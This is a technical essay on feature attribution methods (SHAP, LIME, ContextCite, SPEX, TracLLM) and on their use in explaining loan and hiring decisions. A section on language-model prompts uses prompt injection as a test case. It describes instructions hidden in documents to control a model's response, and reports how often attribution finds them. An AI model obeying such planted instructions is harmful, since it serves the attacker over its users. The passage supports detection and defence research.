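A good score in a deletion test shows that the test's particular way of replacing the top inputs changes the output. This is useful to someone who plans to make the same replacements. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* argues that such tests only encode a particular choice of sensitivity analysis. That criticism seems right if researchers present the score as a general measure of quality.

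### Planted shortcuts

Researchers can also plant a misleading clue in the training data and see whether the explanations reveal it, as in the earlier experiments with snowy wolf photographs and discriminatory ZIP codes. They first have to confirm that the model learned to rely on the clue, by adding and removing it and checking whether the output changes. If the model does rely on it, an explanation that highlights the clue has found a real fault. Passing this test shows that the method can detect reliance on that kind of clue. Such reliance is easier to detect when the clue is confined to one input or one patch of an image than when it is spread over many.

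The choice of reference can decide the result of a test. Suppose a model diagnoses a disease whenever an X-ray has a watermark, and 90% of the training images have one. If we compare a watermarked image with a clean one, SHAP gives the watermark a score of 1. If we compare it with random training images, the score is only 0.1, because most of them have the watermark too. A researcher could wrongly conclude from the second score that SHAP had almost missed the shortcut, when the score was low because of the reference images.

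### Whether people decide better

The most practical test is to show some people a model's predictions with explanations and others the predictions alone, then check both groups' decisions against the correct ones. LIME's 2016 studies didn't include this test. Correct decisions are often easier to establish than correct attributions.

Ribeiro and colleagues cite earlier findings that explanations can make people more willing to accept film recommendations. Greater acceptance is poor evidence of better decisions. Suppose a model is right about 80% of loans, and a loan officer follows it 70% of the time, whether it is right or wrong. With two possible decisions, she is right 62% of the time (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3). If explanations lead her to follow it 90% of the time, again whether it is right or wrong, she is right 74% of the time. Her accuracy rises by 12 points even though the explanations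 haven't helped her tell good predictions from bad ones. When the model is wrong, she now overrules it only 10% of the time instead of 30%. A study therefore has to report results separately for correct and incorrect predictions.

The best kind of explanation also depends on the task. SHAP suits dividing up an amount, as in Lundberg and Lee's study, but an applicant who wants to reverse a loan refusal would probably do better with a list of changes that would get her the loan.

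### What SHAP values can't tell us about a model

People often read attributions as evidence of what would happen if an input changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of researchers who calculated Shapley values for rules about who could join a cancer trial, and took values near zero to mean that a rule had no effect on the measure of survival. The paper proves that such conclusions can be no more reliable than guesses.

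Suppose a model predicts the risk of default from income, and we explain its prediction for someone who earns $40,000. The reference is two people, who earn $20,000 and $60,000. Here are the predictions of three possible models, with straight lines between the points.

| Model | $20,000 | $35,000 | $40,000 | $45,000 | $60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35% | 35% | 30% | 25% | 5% |
| B | 5% | 25% | 30% | 35% | 35% |
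| C | 20% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 20% |

In each model, the average risk for the two reference people is 20%. Efficiency then requires income to get an attribution of +10 points, the difference between 30% and 20%. But a small rise in income lowers the risk in model A, raises it in model B and has no effect in model C. The attribution can also change while the model's predictions for nearby incomes stay the same. If model C gave both reference people a risk of 40%, income would get −10 points, even though the predictions between $35,000 and $45,000 would be unchanged.

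Someone who sees only the +10 can't tell A from B. If she answers "risk rises with income" with probability p, she is right about B with probability p and right about A with probability 1 − p. These add up to 1, as they would if she tossed a coin. In this example, Bilodeau and colleagues' sensitivity is her lowest chance of a correct answer among models like B, and their specificity is her lowest chance among models like A. Their main theorem is that the two can't add up to more than 1.

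The theorem has three conditions.

- **The method:** it is efficient (Bilodeau and colleagues say "complete") and linear. Linear means that if a model is a sum of functions of one input each, an input's attribution depends only on its own function. SHAP with marginal removal meets both requirements, as does Integrated Gradients, which multiplies an input's distance from the reference by the average gradient along the way.
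- **The reference:** it includes cases outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about.
- **The models:** the class of possible models is rich enough to contain any nearby behaviour of interest, continued by straight lines further away. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

The general proof follows the same reasoning as the table. We can pair any behaviour near the case with any attribution by changing the model outside the neighbourhood until the reference outputs have the average that attribution requires. Linearity extends the argument to models with many inputs, because the other inputs can't affect income's attribution when each input contributes separately.

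The theorem concerns what a user can infer from attribution values. SHAP satisfies the stated requirements, so Sarpong and Commey are wrong to describe the result as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. The theorem doesn't cover LIME, because LIME isn't efficient, but this is no evidence that LIME is reliable.

The theorem describes the worst case. If a lender already knows that the risk its model predicts always falls as income rises, it can rule out models B and C, but it can't learn this from the attribution alone.

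Bilodeau and colleagues also claim that these errors are common on average, even in simple models. Their example is the function axⁿ − x at x = 1, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution and the average of xⁿ over the reference is between 1/2 and 1. They state that the attribution and the slope have opposite signs more than a quarter of the time. The proof omits the reference's average value of x, so it holds only if that average is zero. With n = 2, the signs differ 31% of the time if the reference values are split equally between 0.8 and −0.8, but about 2% of the time if every reference value is 0.8.

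### How SHAP did on trained networks

The same paper tested attributions on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten neural networks per dataset and 20 cases per network. The researchers varied one input at a time by up to 10% of its range in each direction. They checked whether the attribution predicted which direction raised the output (the recourse task) and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that input (the spurious-feature task).

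SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. LIME and two gradient methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on images. The tasks concerned small changes, which favoured local methods. The experiments used a version of LIME that sampled only near the case being explained, unlike the default software.

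The recourse test also treated a larger positive attribution as stronger evidence that increasing the input would raise the output, which is a misreading of SHAP. For a linear model, a SHAP value is the slope times the difference between the input's value and its average. If approval becomes more likely as income rises, an applicant with below-average income gets a negative SHAP value for income, which the test would wrongly treat as evidence against raising her income. A user who knew the average could correct for this in a linear model. The same problem may explain why Integrated Gradients did better with each input's minimum as the reference than with its average. No input is below its minimum, so with that reference the attribution has the same sign as the average slope.

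This weakens the experiments as evidence that SHAP values contain no useful information about direction, but it doesn't affect the theorem, which covers every way of interpreting the numbers.

### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model to answer it. To find out whether an input matters near a case, we can try n random values in the range of interest and see whether the output ever changes. Suppose the output can't change faster than L times the change in the input, the range has length δ, and we want to detect any change of at least ε. According to their theorem, the test never reports a change that isn't there, and it detects a real one with probability

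1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

For L = 1, a range of 5% and a change of 1%, each query has a 40% chance of success, and five queries find the change 92% of the time. These figures are slightly too high, because the region where a query succeeds is half as large for a change at the very end of the range. Evenly spaced queries work better for a single input. Four of them, at 0.5%, 2%, 3.5% and 5%, always find a change of 1%.

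The number of model runs required grows exponentially with the number of inputs that we vary together. For ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that it takes about 20,000 runs to detect the same change over 90% of the time. That may be feasible, but all the pixels of an image would require far too many runs. The approach also requires a known limit on how fast the output can change.

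The loan model is small enough to query on every possible input, so the applicant can tell from its eight outputs, without any attribution, which changes would get her the loan.

### When an irrelevant input gets the highest score

In *Explainability is NOT a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) criticize Shapley values on logical grounds. They call a set of inputs an abductive explanation if fixing those inputs guarantees the prediction, whatever values the others take, and no smaller part of the set does. An input is relevant if it belongs to at least one such set. The loan refusal has two abductive explanations, the missed payment alone and short history together with high debt, so all three inputs are relevant.

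Their main example is a classifier with four yes-or-no inputs. We can read it as a bank's rule for sending applications to manual review. The bank reviews an application if the applicant is a new customer and exactly one of three warning signs is present. Our applicant is a new customer with no warning signs, so the bank doesn't review her application.

The absence of all three warning signs guarantees this result for both new and existing customers. Those three inputs form the only abductive explanation, so customer status is irrelevant. The presence of any one warning sign would change the result, so all three are relevant.

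Marques-Silva and Huang calculate the Shapley values by averaging over all 16 possible applicants, treating each as equally common. The table shows how much customer status adds to the probability of a review.

| Warning signs known to be absent | Status unknown | Known to be new | Change | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3/16 | 3/8 | 3/16 | 1/4 |
| One | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Two | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
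| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |

Multiplying the changes by the weights and adding the products gives customer status a score of 11/64, or 0.172. Each absent warning sign gets −0.120. The four scores correctly add up to −3/16, the difference between her result and the average, but customer status has the largest absolute score even though it is irrelevant.

The positive sign has a sensible interpretation. Only new customers are reviewed, so being new makes a review more likely until we know there are no warning signs. Marques-Silva and Huang reject this defence because customer status neither produces her result nor helps to change it. Both descriptions are correct, because the Shapley value describes how her result differs from an average applicant's, while relevance concerns what guarantees her result.

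Changing the reference fixes the problem in this example. If we compare her only with applicants the bank reviews, customer status gets zero, because they are all new customers too, and each absent warning sign gets −1/3. This fits the earlier advice to explain a refusal by comparing the applicant with approved ones, though it won't work for every classifier.

Marques-Silva and Huang also checked all 65,534 non-constant yes-or-no functions of four inputs. They report the share of functions that have each problem in at least one of the 16 possible cases. We can also use their counts to calculate the share of individual cases with each problem.

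| Problem | Functions affected | Cases affected |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant input gets a non-zero score | 99.7% | 75% |
| An irrelevant input outranks a relevant one | 61.7% | 10% |
| A relevant input gets zero | 11.9% | 4% |
| An irrelevant input has the largest score | 1.9% | 0.2% |

The most misleading result is rare, but irrelevant inputs outrank relevant ones often enough to matter. Most of these functions don't resemble anything a lender would train, so the percentages don't measure how often real explanations go wrong. Later, *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) proved more general results about such classifiers, and *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) constructed a misleading example with real-valued inputs and outputs.

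### Corrected scores

Marques-Silva and Huang concluded that Shapley values for explanation are "fundamentally flawed". Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva later blamed the value function instead, in *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024). They kept the Shapley formula but gave a coalition of inputs the value 1 if fixing those inputs guarantees the prediction, and 0 otherwise.

For the bank's review rule, only coalitions with all three warning signs have a value of 1, so the corrected scores are 1/3 for each warning sign and 0 for customer status. For the loan refusal, a coalition guarantees the result if it contains the missed payment, or both short history and high debt. The same coalitions had a value of 1 when we compared the applicant with someone who had none of the problems, so the corrected scores are again 2/3 for the missed payment and 1/6 each for short history and high debt.

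The correction also works for models that output a number, if we set a threshold for how large a change counts. Létoffé and colleagues give an example with two yes-or-no inputs. The output is 1 whenever the first input is 1, and otherwise −1/2 or 3/2, depending on the second. When both inputs are 1, ordinary SHAP gives the first input a score of 0 and the second 1/4, although fixing the first guarantees the output. The corrected scores are 1 and 0, but only if the threshold is below 0.5. At the paper's stated threshold of 0.5, an output of 3/2 would count as similar to 1, so both inputs would be relevant.

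Létoffé and colleagues prove that an input's corrected score is zero exactly when the input is irrelevant. The corrected scores take more computation than ordinary SHAP values. For some types of logical circuit, the ordinary values are quick to calculate but the corrected scores are NP-hard to calculate, which means no known algorithm is fast in every case.

They also tried a correction that takes less computation, which runs the SHAP software on a function that outputs 1 when the prediction stays the same and 0 when it changes. On six small decision trees, ordinary SHAP ranked an irrelevant input above a relevant one in 43 of 112 cases, while the corrected version never did. The trees came from an earlier paper on SHAP's failures, so the comparison is weak evidence about typical models. This correction can't fix SHAP's scores for the bank's review rule, because for yes-or-no outputs it at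 most reverses their signs.

The corrected scores discard a lot of information. A coalition that leads to the same prediction in 99% of possible cases counts no more than one that does so in 1%. In a complicated model, only the full set of inputs may guarantee the prediction, in which case every input gets the same score. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) suggests other measures derived from the Shapley value to address SHAP's theoretical drawbacks. A lender that needs a guarantee has good reason to use the corrected scores, but they are less useful for identifying which inputs usually push the model towards a refusal.

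## Attributing a language model's output to parts of its prompt

Suppose a loan officer gives a language model an applicant's file and asks whether the applicant has missed a payment. LIME and the Shapley value can both help show which document led to the answer, because we can remove parts of a prompt just as we replace columns in a table. But we have to decide what counts as one input and how to turn a written answer into a number, and removing text can leave a prompt that makes no sense.

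### Choosing units, scoring the response and removing text

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) calls the material supplied with a question the context, and each separately scored part of it a source. A source can be a word, a sentence or a whole document. Smaller sources locate the important text more precisely, but they are harder to remove cleanly. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) argues that removing single tokens (the words and word fragments a language model processes) badly corrupts the syntax, so it adapts LIME to whole sentences. *ContextCite* also mainly uses sentences. Its scores predicted the effects of removal less accurately when the sources were single words, perhaps because words depend on each other more than sentences do.

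Removing a sentence can change the meaning of the next one. Suppose a prompt has a sentence about John, then "Charlie lives in New York", then a sentence that begins "He sometimes visits". If we delete the sentence about Charlie, "he" now refers to John. Some researchers replace the removed text with a placeholder, which avoids joining unrelated sentences but gives the model an unusual prompt.

If we let the model write a new answer after each removal, it might say the same thing in different words. The usual solution is to keep the original response fixed and calculate its probability given the altered prompt:

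log p(R | C, Q) = Σ log p(rⱼ | C, Q, r₁, …, rⱼ₋₁)

Here C is the context, Q is the question and r₁, r₂ and so on are the tokens of the response R. To explain one statement in a long response, we sum over only that statement's tokens and keep the earlier tokens fixed. This can hide the statement's dependence on the context. If a response says that someone was born in 1990 and is therefore 34, the age may not be attributed to any part of the context, because it follows from the birth year, which the model has already written.

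*Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) objects that Shapley values have no well-founded theory for open-ended text. Holding the response fixed answers part of this objection, because the value function then returns a number that the Shapley formula can divide among the parts of the prompt. But the scores explain only that exact wording, and removing a document could make the wording less likely without changing the answer.

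Companies that sell access to a model don't always reveal these probabilities. In *TracLLM*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) suggest generating a new response and measuring its overlap with the original using BLEU, a score based on shared word sequences. *RoPE-LIME* (2026) instead uses a smaller open model to score the closed model's response. This avoids repeated calls to the closed model, but the scores describe how the smaller model depends on the prompt, and the closed model may depend on it differently.

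### ContextCite

ContextCite is a version of LIME for generated text. It has four steps.

1. Keep each source with probability 1/2 and delete the rest.
2. Calculate the probability p of the original response and convert it to log odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which suit a linear formula better because they have no upper or lower limit.
3. Repeat this for 32 to 256 random selections of sources.
4. Fit a linear surrogate with the Lasso and use its coefficients as the scores.

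The regression weights all the altered prompts equally, as LIME does when its kernel width is unlimited. Without the Lasso's penalty, the coefficients would therefore converge to the Banzhaf index as the number of selections grew.

A small number of runs can be enough because a statement usually depends on only a few sources. In theory, the number of runs needed grows in proportion to k log d, where d is the number of sources and k is the number that matter. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences, two of which accounted for most of the response.

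Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on two small open models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, with up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. The contexts averaged between 32 and 166 sentences. They deleted the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences and measured the fall in the response's log-probability. They also measured the rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects of random deletions. With only 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat scores based on attention weights, gradients, similarity of meaning and leave-one-out, which deletes one source at a time. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) also reports that linear surrogates can predict the effects of deletion well.

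These tests delete text the same way the fitting does, so they can't show whether deletion was a good choice. Planted instructions provide a more independent check. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides an instruction in a document to control the model's response, so we know which text should score highest.

| Model and attack | Cases | Injection ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, optimized by computer | 91 | 98.9% |
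| Phi-3-mini, written by hand | 20 | 90% |
| Phi-3-mini, optimized by computer | 22 | 85% |

The paper's main text gives a figure of more than 95% for both handwritten and optimized attacks, but its own figure for the handwritten ones is lower. One of the misses may not be a mistake. When Phi-3-mini refused to summarize an article about a town in New York, ContextCite gave the highest score to a sentence about a protester who set himself on fire, and the model refused to discuss that sentence even without the injection.

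According to Cohen-Wang and colleagues, an attribution with 32 runs takes 32 times as much computation as generating the response. The runs can be done in parallel, and the same runs can be used for every statement in the response.

### Two documents that state the same fact

Suppose the applicant's file contains a credit report and a bank letter, and each states that she missed a payment in March. The model answers that she did. For simplicity, assume this answer has probability 1 if the prompt contains at least one of the documents and 0 if it contains neither.

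Removing either document alone doesn't change the output, so leave-one-out gives both a score of 0. The Shapley value gives each document 1/2, as it does for each input of "1 OR 1" when the baseline is "0 OR 0".

Now suppose the credit report lists the missed payment only under an account number, and the letter shows that the account is hers. The response then has probability 1 only if the prompt contains both the report and the letter. For the table, we fit the linear surrogate to all four combinations, using probabilities and no penalty.

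| Scores for the two documents | Either is enough | It takes both |
|---|---|---|
| Each document by itself | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Leave-one-out | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Linear surrogate | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Shapley value | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |

The loan officer can't tell from the equal shares whether the second document confirms the first or completes it, but can tell from leave-one-out. *AttriBoT* (2024), which reduces the computation needed for leave-one-out by using smaller models and scoring groups of sources, describes ContextCite as approximating leave-one-out. That is true when the effects of the sources are additive, but they aren't in either column here.

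The surrogate does worse with more copies. If five documents state the same fact, the Shapley value gives each 1/5, while the surrogate gives each 1/16, because a copy matters only when the other four are absent. A random selection leaves out all five with probability 1/32. With 32 runs, there is a 36% chance that no run leaves out all five, and then the data don't show that the response depended on these documents.

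Cohen-Wang and colleagues suspected that repeated information would cause problems, and recommended testing the surrogate on extra deletions. But a few extra deletions could easily miss this failure too, since they would rarely remove all five copies.

### Shapley values for tokens and documents

*Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) describes TokenSHAP, a method that treats every token of the prompt as a player in the Shapley game. Most prompts have far too many tokens to calculate the Shapley values exactly.

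Attributing output to whole documents is more manageable. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) calculates a Shapley value for each pair of a retrieved document and a token in the response, which could show, for example, which document supplied a date. The calculation is feasible only for short lists of documents. One step also assumes that the documents are independent, which the paper calls unrealistic because documents retrieved for the same question tend to overlap.

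For longer contexts, we can again sample random orders. Wang and colleagues reduce the work by searching for the K most important texts:

1. Divide the context into a small number of groups, at most 2K.
2. Estimate each group's Shapley value.
3. Keep the K groups with the highest values and split each in half.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every remaining group is a single text.

Finding five texts among 200 this way takes about 58 model runs per random order instead of 200. The method, called TracLLM, also averages only the largest contributions, for example the top 20%. If the model needs both documents to produce the response, each contributes 1 in half of the orders and 0 in the other half, so each now scores 1 instead of 1/2. This makes important texts stand out, but the scores are no longer Shapley values and needn't add up to the change in probability.

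### Finding interactions with few runs

Scoring combinations of sources would distinguish the two columns of the document table. Let a and b be 1 if the prompt contains the credit report and the letter, respectively, and 0 if not. The probability of the response is a + b − ab if either document is enough and ab if both are needed. The coefficient of ab, which scores the pair, is −1 in the first case and +1 in the second. But 100 sources have 4,950 pairs and about 75 million sets of five, far too many to test one by one.

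Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, rely on the observation that only a few of these sets matter much. They write the model's output as a sum with one coefficient F(T) for each set of sources T:

f(kept sources) = Σ over T of (−1)^(number of members of T that we keep) × F(T)

For the two documents that state the same fact, F is 3/4 for the empty set and −1/4 for each document and for the pair. SPEX chooses which sources to hide using an error-correcting code, which lets a receiver reconstruct a message from a noisy signal. Each large coefficient leaves a pattern of plus and minus signs across the runs, and decoding that pattern identifies the set of sources the coefficient belongs to.

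In the main experiments, SPEX used 27,648 runs for 37 to 92 inputs and 43,008 for 974 to 1,992. For 14 inputs or fewer, trying every combination would take fewer runs than SPEX, since there are at most 16,384 combinations and SPEX uses 21,504 runs for 14 inputs.

Kang and colleagues measured how well each method predicted the model's output after random parts of the input were hidden. They report R², which is negative if the predictions are worse than always predicting the average output.

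| Task | Inputs | SPEX | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 256–511 words | 0.76 | 0.62 | −6.77 |
| Questions about a paragraph | 128–255 words | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Questions about a paragraph | 256–511 words | 0.48 | 0.43 | −5.29 |
| Questions across articles | 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | −0.31 |

Even exact Shapley values can produce negative R² scores like SHAP's. If a prompt contains five copies of the same fact, each copy's exact Shapley value is 1/5, which predicts that the probability rises gradually as copies are added. The probability actually jumps to 1 with the first copy, so R² is −7.9. As Kang and colleagues acknowledge, Shapley values divide up a total and aren't meant to predict the effects of random removals. Even the best linear surrogate gets an R² of only 0.16 in this example, so adding up separate scores can't describe this behaviour well.

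*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) needs about a tenth as many runs as SPEX for equally accurate predictions. It builds on the observation that strong interactions usually contain smaller strong ones. On two tasks, dropping one member from a strong set left another strong set more than 80% of the time on average. Boosted decision trees are good at learning this kind of structure, so ProxySPEX fits them to the model's outputs for random selections and then extracts the coefficients from the trees; about 200 were enough.

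For n inputs, the ProxySPEX experiments used between 2n log₂ n and 8n log₂ n runs of the model, or about 1,300 to 5,300 runs for 100 inputs. ProxySPEX predicted the model's outputs roughly 15% to 25% better than a Lasso surrogate like ContextCite's. It does less well when a large set of inputs affects the output but its smaller subsets don't. Its list of interactions is also harder to read than one score per source.

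### Surrogates and Shapley values on long prompts

Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared their estimator with KernelSHAP and found that deleting the sources their estimator ranked highest reduced the response's probability more than deleting those KernelSHAP ranked highest, especially when there were few runs. Wang and colleagues made a broader comparison using planted texts and Llama-3.1-8B. In one set of tests, they inserted the same malicious instruction five times into documents averaging about 10,600 to 18,400 words. In another, they planted five false texts for each question in a database from which the system retrieved 50 texts.

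They adjusted the number of runs so that the methods used similar amounts of computation. ContextCite used 500 runs instead of its default of 64, and the Shapley estimates used five random orders for the long documents and ten for the retrieved texts. The table shows precision (the share of a method's selected texts that were planted) and the time per attribution. Each range covers three datasets.

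| Method | Precision, instructions | Seconds | Precision, false texts | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each text by itself | 0.94–0.98 | 4–5 | 0.75–0.87 | 2 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.17–0.21 | 182–464 | 0.24–0.34 | 19–33 |
| Sampled Shapley | 0.68–0.79 | 418–1,043 | 0.71–0.82 | 108–152 |
| ContextCite | 0.72–0.90 | 362–648 | 0.74–0.83 | 102–180 |
| TracLLM | 0.94–0.98 | 359–645 | 0.78–0.89 | 96–144 |

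Leave-one-out fails because, as with the duplicate documents, removing one copy of the instruction leaves the others in place. ContextCite does better than sampled Shapley on all three sets of long documents and about equally well on the retrieved texts. Sampled Shapley's small number of random orders may explain much of the gap. If one copy of the instruction is enough, only the first copy in each order gets credit, so five orders credit about 3.4 of the five copies on average, or 67%. More orders would help, but five already took 17 minutes on the longest documents.

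The method that needs the least computation does almost as well as TracLLM because most of these planted texts work by themselves. It would miss both documents when it takes the two together to produce the response, so this comparison is weak evidence of how well the methods trace answers that combine several sources.

### Dependence, support and reasoning

All these scores measure what Cohen-Wang and colleagues call contributive attribution, which identifies the text that led the model to make a statement, whereas corroborative attribution identifies text that supports the statement. If the model misreads "no missed payments since March" as a missed payment in March, that phrase gets a high score even though it doesn't support the answer. A document can also support an answer and score close to zero if the model learned the same fact in training and didn't need the document.

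Checking whether the sources support an answer therefore takes a separate step, which the attribution can make easier. Cohen-Wang and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B the sources that ContextCite ranked highest for one of its answers and asked it whether the answer followed from them. On two question-answering datasets, this check predicted which answers were correct much better with the top-ranked sources than with the whole context.

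The scores also show little about how the model reasoned. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track. When asked whether it was true that one should not pull the lever, the model wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time. SPEX found that the combination of both occurrences of "trolley" with "pulling" and "lever" counted against the correct answer. Kang and colleagues suggest that the model may have overfitted to the famous version of the problem. This is plausible, but the interaction shows only that the answer depended on those words together. Butler and colleagues similarly say that their method identifies which combinations of inputs matter, and leave how the model uses them to research on its internal workings.

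## Using attributions to assign credit or blame for a decision

People who ask what was to blame for a decision may want to know how it came about, who should be held responsible for it, or how to get a different one. These three questions have different answers for the refused loan applicant.

### Three answers to one refusal

The Shapley value assigns 2/3 of the refusal to the missed payment and 1/6 each to the short history and the high debt. Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility is 1/2 for every input. To get the loan, the applicant has to clear the missed payment and fix one of the other two problems.

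An input's responsibility depends only on how many other inputs must change along with it, and that number is one for each of the three. The missed payment therefore scores no higher than the other two, although both successful plans include it.

The Shapley value is suited to explaining the decision, because it divides the whole difference between her result and the reference applicant's among the inputs. Responsibility is better for some questions of blame. Suppose all three problems are errors, each entered by a different clerk. Correcting only one error wouldn't have got the applicant the loan, so the one-at-a-time test gives each input a score of 0, and every clerk could use that score as an excuse. Each input has a responsibility of 1/2, so by that measure every clerk is partly to blame.

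However, responsibilities aren't shares of a total, and here they add up to 3/2. If the clerks had to pay $900 in compensation between them, they would owe $600, $150 and $150 under the Shapley value. An equal split would also be defensible. A court would probably care more about which clerks had been careless, which neither formula measures.

Both measures also leave out the lender, because they assign numbers only to inputs. Suppose the bank approved all eight kinds of applicant until last month, when it introduced the current rule. We can treat the rule as a fourth input, off before the change and on after it. A coalition then leads to a refusal only if it includes the rule and either the missed payment or both of the other problems.

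| | New rule | Missed payment | Short history | High debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule taken for granted | – | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Rule counted as an input | 7/12 | 1/4 | 1/12 | 1/12 |

More than half of the refusal now goes to the bank's own choice. The formula doesn't determine which row to use, because that depends on whether we think the rule needs defending. If we list only facts about the applicant, we take the rule for granted.

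### Advice on reversing the decision

To advise an applicant, it is better to run the model on possible changes than to read the attributions, and eight runs are enough for the loan model. With a larger model, we would have to search for small sets of changes, and an attribution can suggest where to start. We would then leave out the sets the applicant can't make and run the model on each remaining one to confirm that it changes the decision.

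Comparing our applicant with an approved one always gives a plan that would get the model's approval, which is to copy the approved applicant's values wherever the two differ. Smaller changes might be enough, and the plan may not be possible. If the missed payment is real, for example, our applicant can't remove it and may have to wait until the lender stops counting it.

Datta and colleagues also hope that explanations will help people find errors in their records. The Shapley value is useful for this, since the applicant can check the entries with the largest values first. But if the missed payment turns out to be a mistake, the bank still refuses her after deleting it. Her short history and high debt now get 1/2 each instead of 1/6. The bank therefore has to recalculate the explanation, because just removing the missed payment from the old one would make the remaining problems look minor.

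### Using gender or using something correlated with it

Blame for discrimination depends on which inputs a model uses. Datta and colleagues point out that if the model in their moving company example relies on lifting ability rather than gender, the company may have a "business necessity" defence under US discrimination law, since the job requires lifting.

Suppose half the applicants are women, and 80% of the men but 20% of the women lift well. One version of the model hires everyone who lifts well, regardless of gender. The other hires every man and no women, regardless of how well they lift. An auditor wants to explain why a woman who lifts badly wasn't hired, using all applicants as the reference. Both versions reject her and hire half of all applicants, so the attributions add up to −0.5 in each.

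| Removal | Model uses lifting: gender, lifting | Model uses gender: gender, lifting |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0, −0.50 | −0.50, 0 |
| Conditional | −0.15, −0.35 | −0.35, −0.15 |
| Causal, if gender affects lifting ability | −0.15, −0.35 | −0.50, 0 |

Marginal removal identifies the input that each version uses. With conditional removal, gender counts against her in both versions, so an auditor can't conclude from a negative attribution that the model uses gender. Causal removal gives gender some of the credit for its effect on lifting ability. This is reasonable if the auditor wants to know how being a woman affected her chances, but it doesn't show that the model uses gender directly either.

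Comparing her with a single reference applicant can make the attribution even clearer. If the reference is a man who lifts equally badly, gender gets 0 in the first version and −1 in the second. This comparison is the same as changing the gender on her application and running the model again.

If shoe size replaced lifting ability and had the same correlation with gender, every number in the table would stay the same. An attribution can show that the company uses shoe size instead of gender, but not whether shoe size is a fair requirement for the job. Judging that requires evidence about the work, such as whether shoe size predicts how much furniture people can move.

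The auditor also needs to compare the groups' hiring rates. The version that uses lifting hires 80% of men and 20% of women. The women's rate is a quarter of the men's, far below the 80% rule's threshold. QII's measure of group disparity would attribute the whole gap to lifting ability, because randomizing it makes the two rates equal.

Tracing a gap to an input may not be enough to decide what to do about it. Pan, Cui and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Algorithmic Fairness Through Fairness-Aware Causal Path Decomposition*, object that dividing a gap among inputs ignores how the inputs affect each other. Their example is racial differences in COVID-19 outcomes. Unequal access to care is one of the main causes, but that inequality may come from economic status or food insecurity, which call for different policies.

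Pan and colleagues start with a causal graph, whose arrows show which variables affect which others. They list the routes from the protected trait to the model's prediction, then use the Shapley value to divide the gap among the routes instead of the inputs. At the moving company, women might lift less because of body size or because fewer of them have worked in warehouses. Both routes pass through lifting ability, so an ordinary attribution combines them, although only the second suggests that training could narrow the gap. The method allows for some arrows whose direction is unknown, but two people who disagree about the graph can still divide the same model's gap differently.

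US lending law has recently moved towards the narrower question of whether a lender directly uses a protected characteristic. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements it through Regulation B. On April 22, 2026, the bureau published a rule removing the regulation's "effects test" for neutral practices that disproportionately harm protected groups, with effect from July 21. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the bureau had already stopped using the test in its supervision and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* says it is unclear whether courts will accept the bureau's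 reading of the law.

The change makes marginal removal more relevant to lenders, since marginal removal tests whether a model uses a protected characteristic. But an attribution of zero doesn't rule out intent to discriminate. A lender that wanted to refuse women could remove the sex column and choose other columns because they stand in for it. Marginal removal would then give sex a zero, and evidence of intent would have to come from the lender's emails or design documents.

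### The reasons a lender owes a refused applicant

Under ECOA, a US lender that refuses an applicant must give her specific reasons or tell her how to get them. Regulation B requires the principal reasons, and it isn't enough to tell her that she failed to reach a qualifying score. The official commentary, CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, adds several details:

- The reasons must describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored.
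- The lender can't leave out a principal reason, even if the applicant may not see what it has to do with creditworthiness. "Age of automobile" is the commentary's example.
- The lender needn't explain how or why a factor counted against her, so "length of residence" is enough.
- More than four reasons are unlikely to help her.

The first requirement is a good argument against conditional removal, which can give credit to a postcode that isn't an input to the model. A lender that reported the postcode as a reason for its decision would be citing something it didn't use.

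The commentary doesn't prescribe a method, but it describes two acceptable ones for credit scoring. In both, the lender finds the factors on which the applicant's score fell furthest below the average for a reference group. The methods differ only in that group. One uses applicants who scored "at or slightly above" the minimum passing score, where the lender decides what counts as slightly above, and the other uses all applicants. For a scoring system that adds up points, these shortfalls are exactly the Shapley values under marginal removal, apart from the sign.

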